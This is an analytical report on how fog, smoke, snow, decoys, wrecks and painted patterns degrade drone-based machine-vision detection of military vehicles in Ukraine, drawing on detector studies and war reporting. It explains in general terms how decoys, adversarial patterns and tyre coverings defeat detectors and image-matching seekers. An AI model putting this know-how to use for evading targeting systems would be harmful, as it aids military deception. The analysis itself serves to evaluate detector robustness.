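Falling snow scatters light much as rain does, and its flakes look like bright specks. Settled snow can make detection easier, because a dark truck has more contrast on white than on grass and a warm engine stands out against a cold, even surface. It can also make detection harder by covering parked vehicles. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), which tested detectors on real drone pictures, includes a scene with snow and fog in which every method missed the buses. The paper attributes this to the snow covering them, which made them look unlike the buses the models had learned. The example includes only a handful of buses, too few to estimate how often this happens.

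Several of these effects usually occur together. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (2024) added fog, rain, snow and frost to drone video, and combined rain with poor focus and image noise. It lists frost on the lens or sensor as a separate fault because frost can spoil the picture even in clear air. The benchmark tests target-tracking software rather than detectors, and all its weather is simulated.

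### Smoke

Troops can release smoke within seconds, and the wind usually removes it within minutes. Smoke covers one spot, so the loss of contrast depends on how much smoke the line of sight crosses and very little on the distance to the drone. If visibility inside the cloud is 10 m, a cloud 10 m thick leaves 2% of the contrast, the same as 1 km of the fog in the earlier example. Flying closer improves the picture in fog, but in smoke the drone still has the whole cloud in front of it.

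The particles in ordinary smoke are small, like those in haze, so thermal cameras often see through it. Some military smoke is designed to block thermal radiation too, using larger particles or flakes of metal or graphite that absorb and scatter it. Smoke from burning material can also be hot at first. While hot, it appears as a bright cloud in front of the vehicle and, like the fire in the earlier example, may reduce the contrast of everything else.

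Smoke that hides a truck for a minute may only delay its detection. A detector needs just one clear view, and a system that processes several frames a second is likely to get one when the truck is back in the open. Smoke is a bigger problem for a drone that is already attacking, because software that tracks the target as a patch of pixels loses it. A smoke cloud on an otherwise empty road also attracts an analyst's attention, even if no detector reports it.

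Measurements are scarce. *HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists only one earlier dataset of hazy drone images with labelled objects, A2I2, which has 359 images and relies on artificial smoke. The paper describes the artificial smoke as a drawback because its subject is haze. Visible-light images cannot show how smoke that blocks thermal cameras affects detection.

### Detectors tested in haze

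HazyDet is the largest public test of detectors on hazy drone pictures. Its team, from the Army Engineering University and Nankai University in China, took 600 drone pictures in real fog over towns, countryside and coast. They also made 11,000 synthetic ones by applying the haze formula to clear drone pictures, using distances estimated by a neural network. The labelled objects are cars, trucks and buses.

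The best detector, the team's own, scored 52.0 mAP on synthetic haze and 38.7 on real haze. Its score for trucks fell from 34.0 to 21.9, but the real test pictures contain only 142 trucks, compared with more than 5,000 cars. The lower scores on real haze cannot be attributed to fog alone, because the real pictures also differ in resolution and object size.

Feng and colleagues don't report how the same detectors score in clear weather, so readers can't tell from the study how much haze lowers the scores in total. The study does show how much training matters. It includes several versions of one of the detectors, Faster R-CNN.

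| Faster R-CNN | Synthetic haze | Real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear pictures only | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Same, after the least successful dehazing | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| Same, after the most successful dehazing | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| Trained on synthetic, then real haze | 48.7 | 33.4 |

Dehazing software estimates the clear picture from the hazy one. The nine methods tested changed the score on real haze by between −1.9 and +2.7 points, while training on haze raised it by 11.9. Real examples seem to have mattered most. For another detector, VFNet, the final round of training on only 400 real pictures raised the score on real haze from 25.6 to 35.6. Those pictures came from the same collection as the test, so a detector in unfamiliar fog would probably gain less.

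Synthetic haze may also be easier than real haze. The formula multiplies the noise in the original picture by t along with everything else, so the synthetic picture of a distant truck is less noisy than one a camera would take in real fog. This may be one reason the best dehazing method gained 5.3 points on synthetic haze and only half as much on real haze.

Fog strengths are hard to compare between studies because values of b depend on how each team measures distance, as Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They scale distance from 0 to 1 across a whole set of pictures, so their five strengths, from 0.4 to 3.6, leave between 67% and 3% of the contrast at the greatest distance. Their strongest fog is close to the example of 1 km in fog.

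Their targets were small drones, mostly against the sky. In detectors trained on clear pictures, recall fell much more sharply than precision as the fog thickened, so the detectors mainly missed drones and made few false detections. Replacing part of the training set with foggy versions of the same pictures removed most of the loss. Most of the benefit came from including any foggy pictures at all, and varying their share between 30% and 100% made less difference.

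The sky is an easy background, though, and fog may cause more false alarms over land. *Teaching in adverse scenes* found that in dense fog, blurred structures on the ground looked more like targets and led to false detections. Feng and colleagues show similar errors among their own detector's failures. A detector for military vehicles may therefore miss more vehicles and raise more false alarms in fog.

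### Real weather and several frames

*Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions*, by van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025) at TNO, uses real test footage. From March to December 2023, the team filmed grassy dunes with fixed cameras mounted 30 m up, and used weather-station data to help select videos with wind, rain and haze. The people, vehicles and animals in them average 15 to 19 pixels across, about the size relevant to drone video.

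Van Lier and colleagues compared an ordinary YOLOv8, which takes one colour frame, with a version that takes three grey frames in place of the three colour channels and can therefore use movement as well as appearance. Without any training on bad weather, the three-frame version scored on average 21 points higher on a 100-point scale than both the ordinary one and a traditional method that compares frames. The researchers call the other two highly unreliable in all the bad weather they tested. They had expected that swaying plants and falling drops might confuse a detector that uses movement, but the three-frame version performed well.

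The test sets are small, with 79 frames for rain and 245 for haze, and the rain was about 5 mm an hour. Objects in the clear-weather set averaged 12 pixels, smaller than those in the bad-weather sets, so comparing the scores would understate the effect of the weather. The biggest obstacle to using the result in Ukraine is that the camera was fixed. On a drone, the software would first have to align the frames, which is harder in fog because less detail is visible.

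### Fog modes on Ukrainian cameras

In early 2026, the Ukrainian manufacturer Ukrspecsystems updated the software of cameras on reconnaissance drones, including its Shark. According to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, which relayed a report by Kyiv Post, the update adds modes for fog and haze, dusk, flat light and harsh shadows. The modes work in real time and require no new equipment. One of the updated cameras combines full-HD video and a 30-fold optical zoom with a thermal module and a laser rangefinder. The company claims that the pictures are clearer, but the article includes no test with a detector.

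Under the haze formula, such a mode would restore the truck at 500 m by subtracting the airlight and multiplying what remains by 7. The truck's difference from the grass returns to 60, but the noise grows from 2 to 14, about as large as the natural variation in the grass. The truck would look grainy but recognisable. At 1 km the software would have to multiply by 50, which raises the noise to 100 and hides the truck. More sophisticated methods smooth out the noise but may also erase small vehicles.

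Dehazing helps an operator at a screen because people struggle to see a difference of 8 levels in a grey picture. A detector trained on such pictures depends less on visible contrast. Pouladi and colleagues found that dehazing helped detectors trained only on clear pictures, while detectors trained on fog gained little and sometimes got worse. In one video with their strongest fog, dehazing lowered the tracking score of a YOLO11 detector trained half on foggy pictures from 0.58 to 0.11, where 1 means no errors. In the same video, it raised the score of the smallest YOLO11, trained only on clear pictures, from 0 to 0.28. These scores come from a single video, and another might reverse the order.

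How good a dehazed image looks is also a poor guide to how much it will help a detector. RIDCP, the dehazing method that helped most in the HazyDet test, was among the worst at reproducing the clear original by the usual measures of image quality. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the benefit for later tasks depends closely on what the later model was trained on. Van Lier and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of dehazing to the loss of features that a detector needs, especially for small objects.

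Unlike the dehazing in these studies, modes inside the camera can work on the sensor's full range of brightness before the camera compresses the video, and so keep faint differences that would otherwise never reach the server. That could help a detector as well as an operator. But a mode also changes the look of the footage, so a model that has never trained on its output faces another distribution shift each time an operator switches it on. The benefit to detectors will remain unknown until someone runs the same model on footage of the same scene with the mode on and off.

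### Attacks under fog

Russian forces have repeatedly used fog to move around Pokrovsk, in Donetsk Oblast. In November 2025 a pilot from the Ukrainian drone unit Dovbush's Hornets told the BBC that thick fog had prevented aerial reconnaissance for several days. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of the interview, *Під прикриттям туману* (2025), he said this was why the Russians had dared to send in a column of vehicles, which attack drones would normally have destroyed quickly. The BBC confirmed that a video of Russian soldiers driving cars and motorcycles along a foggy road showed the southern edge of Pokrovsk.

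Other Ukrainian soldiers describe the same habit on a smaller scale. In *Узнали из перехватов* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, Daniil Borysenko, an intelligence officer in the Rubizh Brigade, says that Russian infiltrators take advantage of fog, rain and other conditions that limit what reconnaissance drones can see. *Enemy is trying to infiltrate northern part of Pokrovsk*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, quotes a similar statement from the military command in the area. Fog also hides Ukrainian movements. In UNIAN's *Туман усилил активность врага под Покровском*, a mortar battery commander with the call sign Reno says that it lets his side bring in ammunition, rotate troops and evacuate people.

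Fog doesn't stop all drones. According to Censor.NET's *Drones from "Dovbush’s Hornets" thwarted Russian armoured breakthrough in fog near Pokrovsk*, pilots from the same unit as the pilot who spoke to the BBC found an armoured column in thick fog and hit it. The source is a video the unit released. Fog can thin within an hour, so the unit could be grounded for days and still catch a column at another time.

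The best-documented case is a Russian attack in fog towards the village of Hruzke on 13 November 2026, with three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten lighter vehicles. David Axe's *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian Tanks* explains that most first-person-view drones on both sides have simple daylight cameras that see poorly in fog, while those with thermal cameras are more expensive and rarer. Axe's later article, which 24 Kanal published in Ukrainian, cites a military mapper named Vitaly, who said that fog had halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights. The Russian vehicles got far enough to unload their infantry. Ukraine's 1st Assault Regiment then hit ten vehicles and 30 soldiers by its own count, using Dart fixed-wing drones with thermal cameras.

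Axe concludes that these cameras see through fog. The attack is evidence that they saw well enough that day at the distances from which the drones struck, but it doesn't show how thick the fog was. The pilots may have known where to look from reconnaissance or radio intercepts, and nothing in the account indicates that a detector found the vehicles. All these reports come from the Ukrainian side or from journalists who rely on it, so they probably leave out Russian columns that went unseen.

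### Days without footage

Drones record less footage on foggy days because fog grounds some of them. As an invented example, suppose that ten vehicles move along a stretch of front each day, in a month with 20 clear days and 10 foggy ones. On clear days drones film all the vehicles, and the detector finds 75% of those filmed. On foggy days half the drones stay on the ground, and the detector finds 20% of the vehicles filmed.

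| | Vehicles moving | Filmed by a drone | Found by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clear days | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 10 foggy days | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Whole month | 300 | 250 | 160 |

The detector found 160 of the 250 vehicles in the recorded footage, a recall of 64%, and 53% of all the vehicles that moved. If Russian units wait for fog and twice as many vehicles move on foggy days, recall on the footage falls only to 57%, but the detector finds 42.5% of all the vehicles that moved. A figure like Avengers' 70% describes video streams, so it leaves out every vehicle that no drone filmed.

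The fog in footage is also likely to be thin, since crews fly when they expect to see something. Those who fly in thicker fog may go closer or use thermal cameras. A detection rate measured on "foggy footage" would then apply to light fog and short distances, and may be much too high when visibility is 200 m.

The well-known drone image collections used for training, including VisDrone, also consist mostly of pictures taken in clear air, according to Feng and colleagues. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that every sequence in Anti-UAV300, a large collection for tracking drones from the ground, was filmed in clear weather, including those shot at night. Ukraine's own collection may cover more kinds of weather, since the Avengers team records the season of its footage and drones have flown there through several winters. But its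 5 million frames could still include few that show dense fog, and the ministry has not published how many do.

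## Decoys and false alarms

A decoy is an object made or placed so that the enemy mistakes it for a real target. Decoys make a detector report vehicles that are not there, and they work well in clear air and good light, while nets, darkness and fog mostly make it miss real vehicles. Armies used decoys long before they had drones. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, cites the wooden "Quaker guns" of the American Civil War.

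### Three kinds of false alarm

A detector can report a target where there is none for three reasons. It may mistake background, such as a bush or a rut, for a vehicle. It may correctly recognise the shape of a tank, but the tank is an inflatable decoy. Or it may correctly recognise a real tank that has already burned out. Some evaluators count all of these as false alarms and others count only some, so two detectors with the same published false-alarm rate can perform very differently in the field.

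*Measuring economic activity from space* (2021), which counted flying airplanes in satellite images, defined a false alarm narrowly, as background that the detector mistook for an airplane. Of 25,747 detections, 410 (1.6%) were false alarms. The definition suited airplanes in flight, because dummies and wrecks stay on the ground, but over a battlefield it would leave out every decoy that the detector mistook for a real target.

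More pixels and better training reduce background errors, because a bush and a truck look different. Training can also separate real machines with similar shapes. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a detector for excavators kept mistaking ground graders, another construction machine, for excavators. Retraining its classifier with graders as a separate class raised precision from 81% to 91%. Engineers in Ukraine could likewise add a class for inflatable tanks, but decoy makers, unlike grader makers, redesign their products to look more like the detector's targets.

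A good replica has the same features as a tank, so a detector that gives it a high score for "tank" is doing what it was trained to do. A better network would only give it a higher score. The same is true of a tank disabled by a small drone, which may still have its hull, turret and barrel in place. Telling either from a working tank takes evidence other than shape, such as heat, movement or what was in the same spot last week.

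Most replicas have faults, but these may be too small to show up in drone video. According to Janes, the Czech company Inflatech claims an "optical granularity" of 0.2 m for its inflatables and a thermal one of 0.6 m, which presumably means the size of the smallest details that match the original. A full-HD camera with the 32-degree view from the earlier examples has to be within about 670 m for one pixel to cover less than 0.2 m. A 640-pixel thermal camera with the same view has to be equally close for one pixel to cover less than 0.6 m. From farther away, most of the differences are smaller than one pixel, and no amount of training can recover them. But the zoom camera on the Mavic 3T could show details of 0.2 m from about 1.8 km in clear air.

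Inflatech also claims that its decoys look real from about 1,500 m through the camera of an RQ-20, an American reconnaissance drone. Janes reports no test of the claim, and the distance would depend on the camera's zoom.

### Inflatables, foam and scrap metal

The best-documented Ukrainian decoys come from Metinvest, the country's largest steelmaker. Its staff first built fake weapons in 2022 to make their undefended plant look defended. By September 2023 the company had supplied more than 250 decoys to Ukrainian troops and could make 10 to 15 a month, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report. The workers build howitzers, mortars and radars from foam, plastic pipe, wood, old tyres and scrap metal, using specifications found on the internet. A Soviet-era D-20 howitzer takes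 four days, an American M777 two weeks and a 35D6M radar up to a month. Each costs between a few hundred and a few thousand euros.

Metinvest uses Russian strikes to judge its decoy designs. A manager told reporters that if a decoy stands too long without being hit, the company knows it has to change the design. Ukrainian engineers similarly use new footage to find where their models fail.

*Forbes* (2025), Euromaidan Press' summary of an article by Vikram Mittal, describes another Ukrainian decoy, a crude BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle made of canvas over a wooden frame. It might mislead a distant drone but probably not a close one. The summary also describes more elaborate Leopard 2 decoys made of solid wooden panels, so heavy that troops need a truck to move them.

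Inflatables are easier to move. The Los Angeles Times' *Inflatable tanks and missiles* (2023) reported that Inflatech makes more than 30 models, including tanks, howitzers, aircraft and HIMARS rocket launchers. Its inflatable Leopard 2A4 weighs 44 kg, and ANSA's *Presentazione di nuovi veicoli militari in Repubblica Ceca* (2024) says a trained operator can inflate it in a few minutes. Inflatech does not publish prices. Maurin, who founded a decoy company, says high-end inflatable armoured vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000.

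It is less clear how many of these inflatables reach Ukraine. Inflatech's chief executive, Vojtech Fresser, has repeatedly declined to say whether Ukrainian forces use them. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) found no official confirmation that Ukraine was using any Western-made decoys, but a year later the outlet reported that Inflatech had supplied inflatable Leopards. Army Recognition's *Czech-made M270 MLRS inflatable decoy from Inflatech tricks Russian strike forces* describes a Russian strike on one of the company's fake rocket launchers.

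Russia has its own decoy manufacturer, Rusbal, and also buys from China. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports a Telegraph investigation that found advertisements on Chinese and Russian trading sites for inflatable aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and air-defence systems. The Chinese company Gauss is one of the makers. Some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, and the sellers claim that some models imitate the heat and radio signals of the originals. They also offer camouflaged shelters that give off heat as if they held equipment, so heat from under a net would not be reliable evidence that anything is there.

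Beyond its outline, a real vehicle gives off other cues, and makers have tried to reproduce most of them.

| Cue | Inflatable | Wood, foam and scrap | Wreck or unserviceable vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Life-size, but sags when it loses air | Rigid, often convincing from close up | Real, apart from any damage |
| Heat | Warm air inside some models | Metal parts, sometimes heated | Sun-warmed metal, no engine heat |
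| Radar reflection | Built-in reflectors in some models | Reflectors made from scrap | Real metal |
| Tracks | None of its own | Those of the truck that brought it | Old ones, if any |
| Activity | Motorised turrets or a remote-controlled base in a few | Usually none | None |

A decoy's thermal image is a common weak point. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Armed Forces' equipment allegedly destroyed by Russians*, which cites CNN, reports that plywood gives off too little heat to pass as a real target on drones with thermal guidance, so builders add metal to correct this. Metinvest added metal to its decoy howitzers for the same reason, and heats some of them to imitate a gun that has been firing. Inflatech shapes the inside of its decoys so that warm air collects in the right places. Decoys don't have to be as hot as a vehicle with its engine running, because many real vehicles are parked and cold.

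Radar reflection doesn't affect a detector that works on video, but it matters if someone checks the detection with radar. The foam Gerbera drones that Russia sends along with armed ones are designed to imitate an attack drone's radar signature, not a target in video.

A decoy can give itself away by moving in a way that doesn't match its appearance. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests a way to expose disguised uncrewed boats by comparing the class a detector assigns to a vessel with how the vessel moves. This kind of check doesn't work on a stationary decoy among parked vehicles, because there is no movement to compare. Moving decoys may soon be common, as the Ukrainian company TEMERLAND is developing dummy tanks mounted on civilian trucks that operators can drive remotely.

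People also judge whether a vehicle is real by how its crew treats it. A howitzer standing alone in an open field looks suspicious, so troops have to put decoys under nets and dig trenches around them, as they would with real guns, according to the head of Metinvest's workshop. An ordinary detector is less likely to use these cues, because it mainly scores the object and its immediate surroundings. It may give an uncovered decoy a higher score than a real gun under a net, in which case raising the confidence threshold would discard the real gun before the decoy.

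### Who reports the strikes

Most reports of strikes on decoys come from people with a reason to publicise them. Metinvest, for example, counts each destroyed decoy as a success. In Metinvest (2023), the company's adaptation of a Wall Street Journal report, the head of its decoy workshop says that Russian forces have struck about half of the 250 decoys it supplied, or about 125. He showed the reporters a video of a drone crashing beside a decoy, and fragments of two drones that had hit fake radars. The Ukrainian military declined to comment. Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*, relaying CNN in the same year, gives a larger number in its headline.

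Even if the figure of half is accurate, it doesn't measure how often observers mistook a decoy for a real target. Suppose Russian drones film each decoy 100 times before it wears out or troops remove it, and each viewing independently has a 0.7% chance of leading to a strike. About half of the decoys would be hit (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5), although more than 99% of the viewings led to no strike. Alternatively, Russian crews may have mistaken nearly every decoy for a real target but lacked the ammunition to attack them all.

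Russia has an interest in claiming that its strikes hit real targets. Business Insider's *Ukraine's decoys are getting even more elaborate* (2023) reported that a Russian video from September 2023 showed a strike on a supposed radar, which Metinvest said was one of its dummy P-18s. Both Russia and Metinvest had an interest in their own version of the event. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* cites Russian claims to have destroyed more HIMARS launchers than Ukraine had received. Decoys could explain part of the excess, but so could double counting or invented successes.

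The prices in these accounts also come from interested parties. A Metinvest manager said that Russia had fired Kh-35 missiles worth about €1 million at a fake radar that cost $1,000. Mykola Oleshchuk, then commander of Ukraine's air force, claimed in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit mock Patriot air-defence systems and mock fighter jets, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*.

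Evidence that a decoy worked is stronger when the side that was fooled admits it. In January 2026 a BM-35 drone of the Russian unit Rubicon hit what looked like an F-16 at an airfield near Kropyvnytskyi. Some Russians celebrated, but the drone's own video showed an air intake of the wrong shape and drooping wings, and Rubicon acknowledged that the aircraft was fake, according to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026). The operator either missed these faults or saw them too late. Because they were visible in the footage, a detector trained on good pictures of F-16s might have given the dummy a low score.

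Oryx's *Hit or Miss* (2022), an independent list of strikes by Russian Lancet and Kub drones, notes that the videos Russia published even include strikes on obvious decoys. The list depends on which videos Russia chose to release. A decoy that looks obvious to an analyst who can replay a video may have been much harder to recognise through a live feed from a moving drone.

Ukrainian crews have also spotted Russian decoys. Euromaidan Press describes a Ukrainian drone video of what appeared from a distance to be a group of T-72 tanks. A closer look showed that they were inflatables, as the pixel figures would suggest. Reports like this can't include decoys that nobody recognised.

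As far as the reports show, people chose the targets in all these cases. No public source appears to give the rate at which a machine detector mistook decoys for real targets, either in Ukraine or on a test range. Wang and colleagues report recall for plastic vehicles and other targets combined. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary footage would not show how well a detector rejects decoys, because such footage may contain few of them.

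### Wrecks and retired equipment

Wrecks can cause false alarms even though nobody placed them as decoys. Much destroyed equipment stays where it was hit, and front-line areas that both armies have fought over for months can hold more wrecks than working vehicles. A detector can learn to recognise a missing turret or a collapsed, burnt-out hull, but a vehicle that has only lost a track or been abandoned may look the same as a parked one with its crew inside.

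Wrecks could also inflate published counts, such as the defence ministry's 12,000 detections a week, because a wreck that drones pass over every day can be counted many times.

A tank that appears at the same coordinates in every video for two weeks is probably a wreck, so analysts can mark it on a map and software can stop raising alerts for it. This takes little effort and doesn't require a better detector, but the software may also miss a working vehicle that the enemy parks in the same place.

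Operators can also use heat to judge whether a vehicle was recently active or is abandoned. CSIS describes one drone that lets them do this, the X10D from the American company Skydio, whose thermal camera measures temperature. A warm engine is strong evidence that a vehicle works. A cold engine is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a working tank can be as cold as a disabled one after a few hours with its engine off.

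Armies also turn disabled vehicles into decoys. A Lancet struck what appeared to be a Ukrainian radar but was a decoy made from a wrecked vehicle, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Metinvest adapted. Večernji list reports that the United States gave Ukraine F-16s that cannot fly, which are used for training and can also serve as decoys. No detector could distinguish them by shape from flyable F-16s of the same version.

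In November 2026, Russian troops began mounting mock gunners and machine guns on vehicles that no longer run and placing them along roads, according to UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026). The decoys imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) reports that they are probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, such as the American Hornet-2, which Russian military bloggers say can identify targets by itself. UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

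The purpose of the dummies is also a guess, which comes from Ukrainian channels that monitor Russian activity, not from the Russian troops who put them up. Mannequins fooled people before drones with machine vision were in use. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence site, describes footage from early in the full-scale war of mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv drawing fire from Russian tanks. Dummies by a highway may equally be meant for human pilots.

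### How decoys lower precision

Without measured rates, invented numbers can still illustrate how much decoys matter. Suppose an area holds 20 real vehicles and 30 decoys. The detector reports 80% of the vehicles and 70% of the decoys, and never mistakes background for a vehicle. Its 37 reports are 16 vehicles and 21 decoys, so only 43% are real. A second check, perhaps a closer flight or a thermal image, then rejects 60% of the reported decoys but also 10% of the reported vehicles. Averaged over many such areas, this leaves 14.4 vehicles and 8.4 decoys, so 63% of the remaining reports are real.

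| | Vehicles | Decoys | Total | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Reported by the detector | 16 | 21 | 37 | 43% |
| Left after the second check | 14.4 | 8.4 | 22.8 | 63% |

The detector's precision is barely better than the 40% that picking objects at random would give. It reports 80% of the vehicles and 70% of the decoys, so it raises the ratio of vehicles to decoys by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14. The second check keeps 90% of the reported vehicles and 40% of the reported decoys, which raises the ratio by a further factor of 2.25. A more sensitive detector would not help, because one that reported every vehicle and decoy in the area would have 100% recall but only 40% precision.

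The second check lowers recall from 80% to 72%. Another check of the same quality, based on independent evidence, would raise precision to 79% and lower recall to 65%. A single check that loses 10% of the vehicles would have to reject 92% of the decoys reported as vehicles to reach 90% precision.

If the same area also holds 40 wrecks and the detector reports half of them, the share of real targets among its reports drops from 43% to 28%. The detector would still have no false alarms under the satellite study's narrow definition, because it never mistook background for a vehicle.

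Precision also depends on the ratio of decoys to vehicles, which the enemy controls. With five decoys in the area instead of 30, the same detector would have a precision of 82%. A test with few decoys is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform once the enemy has a few hundred.

### Maurin's case for deceiving the machine

In October 2026 Édouard Maurin, of the decoy company Fog Defence, argued that deception should target the whole automated chain that turns sensor data into decisions, not only the enemy commander. Maurin claims that drones now observe so much of the battlefield that hiding alone can no longer protect moving troops. Since the enemy will see something, Maurin argues, a unit should add false signals until the enemy draws the wrong conclusion or can't tell which signals matter.

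In his account, a decoy can do this in two ways. If the classifier accepts it, the enemy gets a false picture and may act on it. If the classifier eventually rejects it, the decoy has still used up analysts' attention or computing capacity. An earlier essay in War on the Rocks proposed using decoys, fake signals and odd arrangements of real equipment to produce scenes that neither software nor people can interpret.

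Maurin calls both effects hypotheses, because classifiers' decisions are not public, and stresses that not every targeting chain is automated. He cites Operation Vivaldi in September 2026, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps used fake signals. The corps credited deception with much of the operation's success, but it also struck Russian drone crews and jammed their drones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of deception, let alone its effect on software.

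Maurin's reasoning assumes that software makes enough of the decisions that fooling it matters. That was doubtful in 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine vision still relied on people to tell targets apart. In 2026, a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology programme, said that a person approves every strike, according to Berliner Zeitung. Where that holds, a decoy that fools the detector only triggers an alert, and the person who sees the alert may recognise the decoy. The reports about the Hornet-2 suggest that some drones now choose targets themselves, and for those drones his assumption is much more plausible.

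The claim that decoys use up computing capacity is weaker than the claim that they use up attention. A detector like YOLO processes the whole frame in a single pass, which takes nearly the same computing time whether the frame shows one tank or 30. Decoys use up resources needed after detection, such as slower models for difficult footage, drones for a closer look, and analysts' time. Suppose the 37 reports from the earlier example arrive in one hour, and analysts have time to check 20. If they pick reports at random, they reach about nine of the 16 real vehicles. Without the decoys, they would have had time to check all 16. The decoys therefore keep about seven real vehicles from being checked, even if nobody fires at a decoy.

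A decoy can have this effect as long as it can't be ruled out at first look. Its price matters more than its realism. Maurin puts the price of a mass-produced first-person-view drone at $400, before its explosive and any special sensor, so a $10,000 inflatable would have to attract 25 such drones to cost the enemy as much as it cost its owner. He concludes that a decoy for this purpose should cost a fraction of $400, but acknowledges that nobody has documented electronic decoys that cheap in use. Metinvest's cheapest decoys, at a few hundred euros, come closer to that price. A more expensive decoy may still be worth buying if it saves a real tank, though that benefit is harder to count.

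He also expects any advantage to be short-lived, because a classifier retrained on confirmed fakes will recognise them. That holds if the fakes look different from the originals at the distance where the detector works. Decoy makers can also change the design, as Metinvest does.

### The claim that AI exposes decoys

CSIS, by contrast, claims without any measurement that AI software counters decoys because it does not get tired and detects distinctions that people miss. If so, a decoy that fools a person may not fool the detector, and Maurin's false pictures would rarely form.

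An analyst in the eighth hour of a shift may accept a decoy that he would have questioned in the first, while a detector gives the same picture the same score at any hour. But that consistency also means that if a detector mistakes a certain inflatable tank for a real one at a certain distance, it will probably make the same mistake with most copies of it under similar conditions, whereas two tired analysts may disagree and look again.

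Software can find a subtle distinction only if the camera records it. If a drone is close enough to record drooping wings or a wrongly shaped air intake, a detector trained on thousands of examples could well become better than most people at spotting such faults. That advantage disappears when each vehicle covers only a few pixels. CSIS also mentions combining several sensors, which could reveal a decoy that has the right shape but the wrong temperature. In its Skydio example, however, the operator interprets the temperatures, not the software.

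The training examples also need correct labels. If a labeller marks an inflatable T-72 as a real tank, the model learns to detect such decoys as tanks. Engineers can correct the label when a later flight or a strike exposes the decoy. Decoys that are never exposed stay in the training data labelled as tanks, and these are likely to include the most convincing ones.

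## Paint and patterns aimed at machine vision

Paint can make a detector miss a real truck in plain view by hiding or altering the features the detector learned to look for, whereas a decoy imitates those features where there is no target. A person looking at the same picture still sees a truck, and may notice it sooner than a plain green one. The cages and improvised armour that crews weld to their vehicles also change how the vehicles look, but their purpose is to protect against explosives.

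### Unfamiliar looks, stored pictures and computed patterns

Paint and added objects can interfere with machine vision in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. News reports tend to describe all such measures as confusing the AI.

The simplest way paint can mislead a detector is by making a vehicle look unfamiliar. A detector trained on plain green trucks has learned how the edges of the cab, the bed and the wheels fit together. White stripes add strong edges that cut across these parts, and the early layers of the network respond to them as readily as to the real outline. This is a distribution shift in the object itself. The painter doesn't need to know anything about the model, but can't predict how far its score will fall. The remedy is to train the detector on pictures of striped trucks.

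Some missiles have no trained detector and instead compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target. A common measure of the match is correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. If something covers a fraction f of the compared area, and its brightness is unrelated to the original but has the same average and spread, the correlation falls to about 1 − f. Covering 30% of the area would lower it to about 0.7, and a missile that requires a higher correlation would reject the target. Updating the stored picture would fix this without any training.

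An adversarial pattern is a pattern computed to make a particular model err. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the American think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a classifier label it a rifle. Such a pattern works best against the model it was computed for and may do little to others. The model's operators can train it on the pattern once they know of it, or replace the model.

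No published account suggests that anyone used an algorithm to generate the patterns on Russian trucks or aircraft. The tyres on Russia's bombers best fit the explanation that they disrupt matching against stored pictures, and the striped trucks best fit the explanation that they look unfamiliar to a detector.

### Tyres on the bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed coverings on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 km from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed that the coverings were tyres, on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers. *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, an article on the American defence news site The War Zone, argued that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that find their targets by matching them to a stored image.

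Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official said the missile flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared seeker to find a target that matches a picture loaded before launch. Such missiles generally abort the attack if they find no match. Tyres laid on a wing would break up its shape in infrared for much of the day, because they warm and cool at a different rate from the wing's thin metal.

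The main evidence for this explanation is the timing, since no tyres had appeared after crude Ukrainian drones repeatedly attacked Engels-2 earlier. However, the base was beyond the Neptune's claimed range of about 400 km, and other observers thought the tyres might just be there to absorb some of the damage from drones. The War Zone also saw a precedent in the Black Sea Fleet, whose ships had been repainted with large dark areas at about the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow, another missile that uses image matching.

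A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used tyres on wings as an example in a talk about AI. She said that with tyres on top, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as confirmation of its theory.

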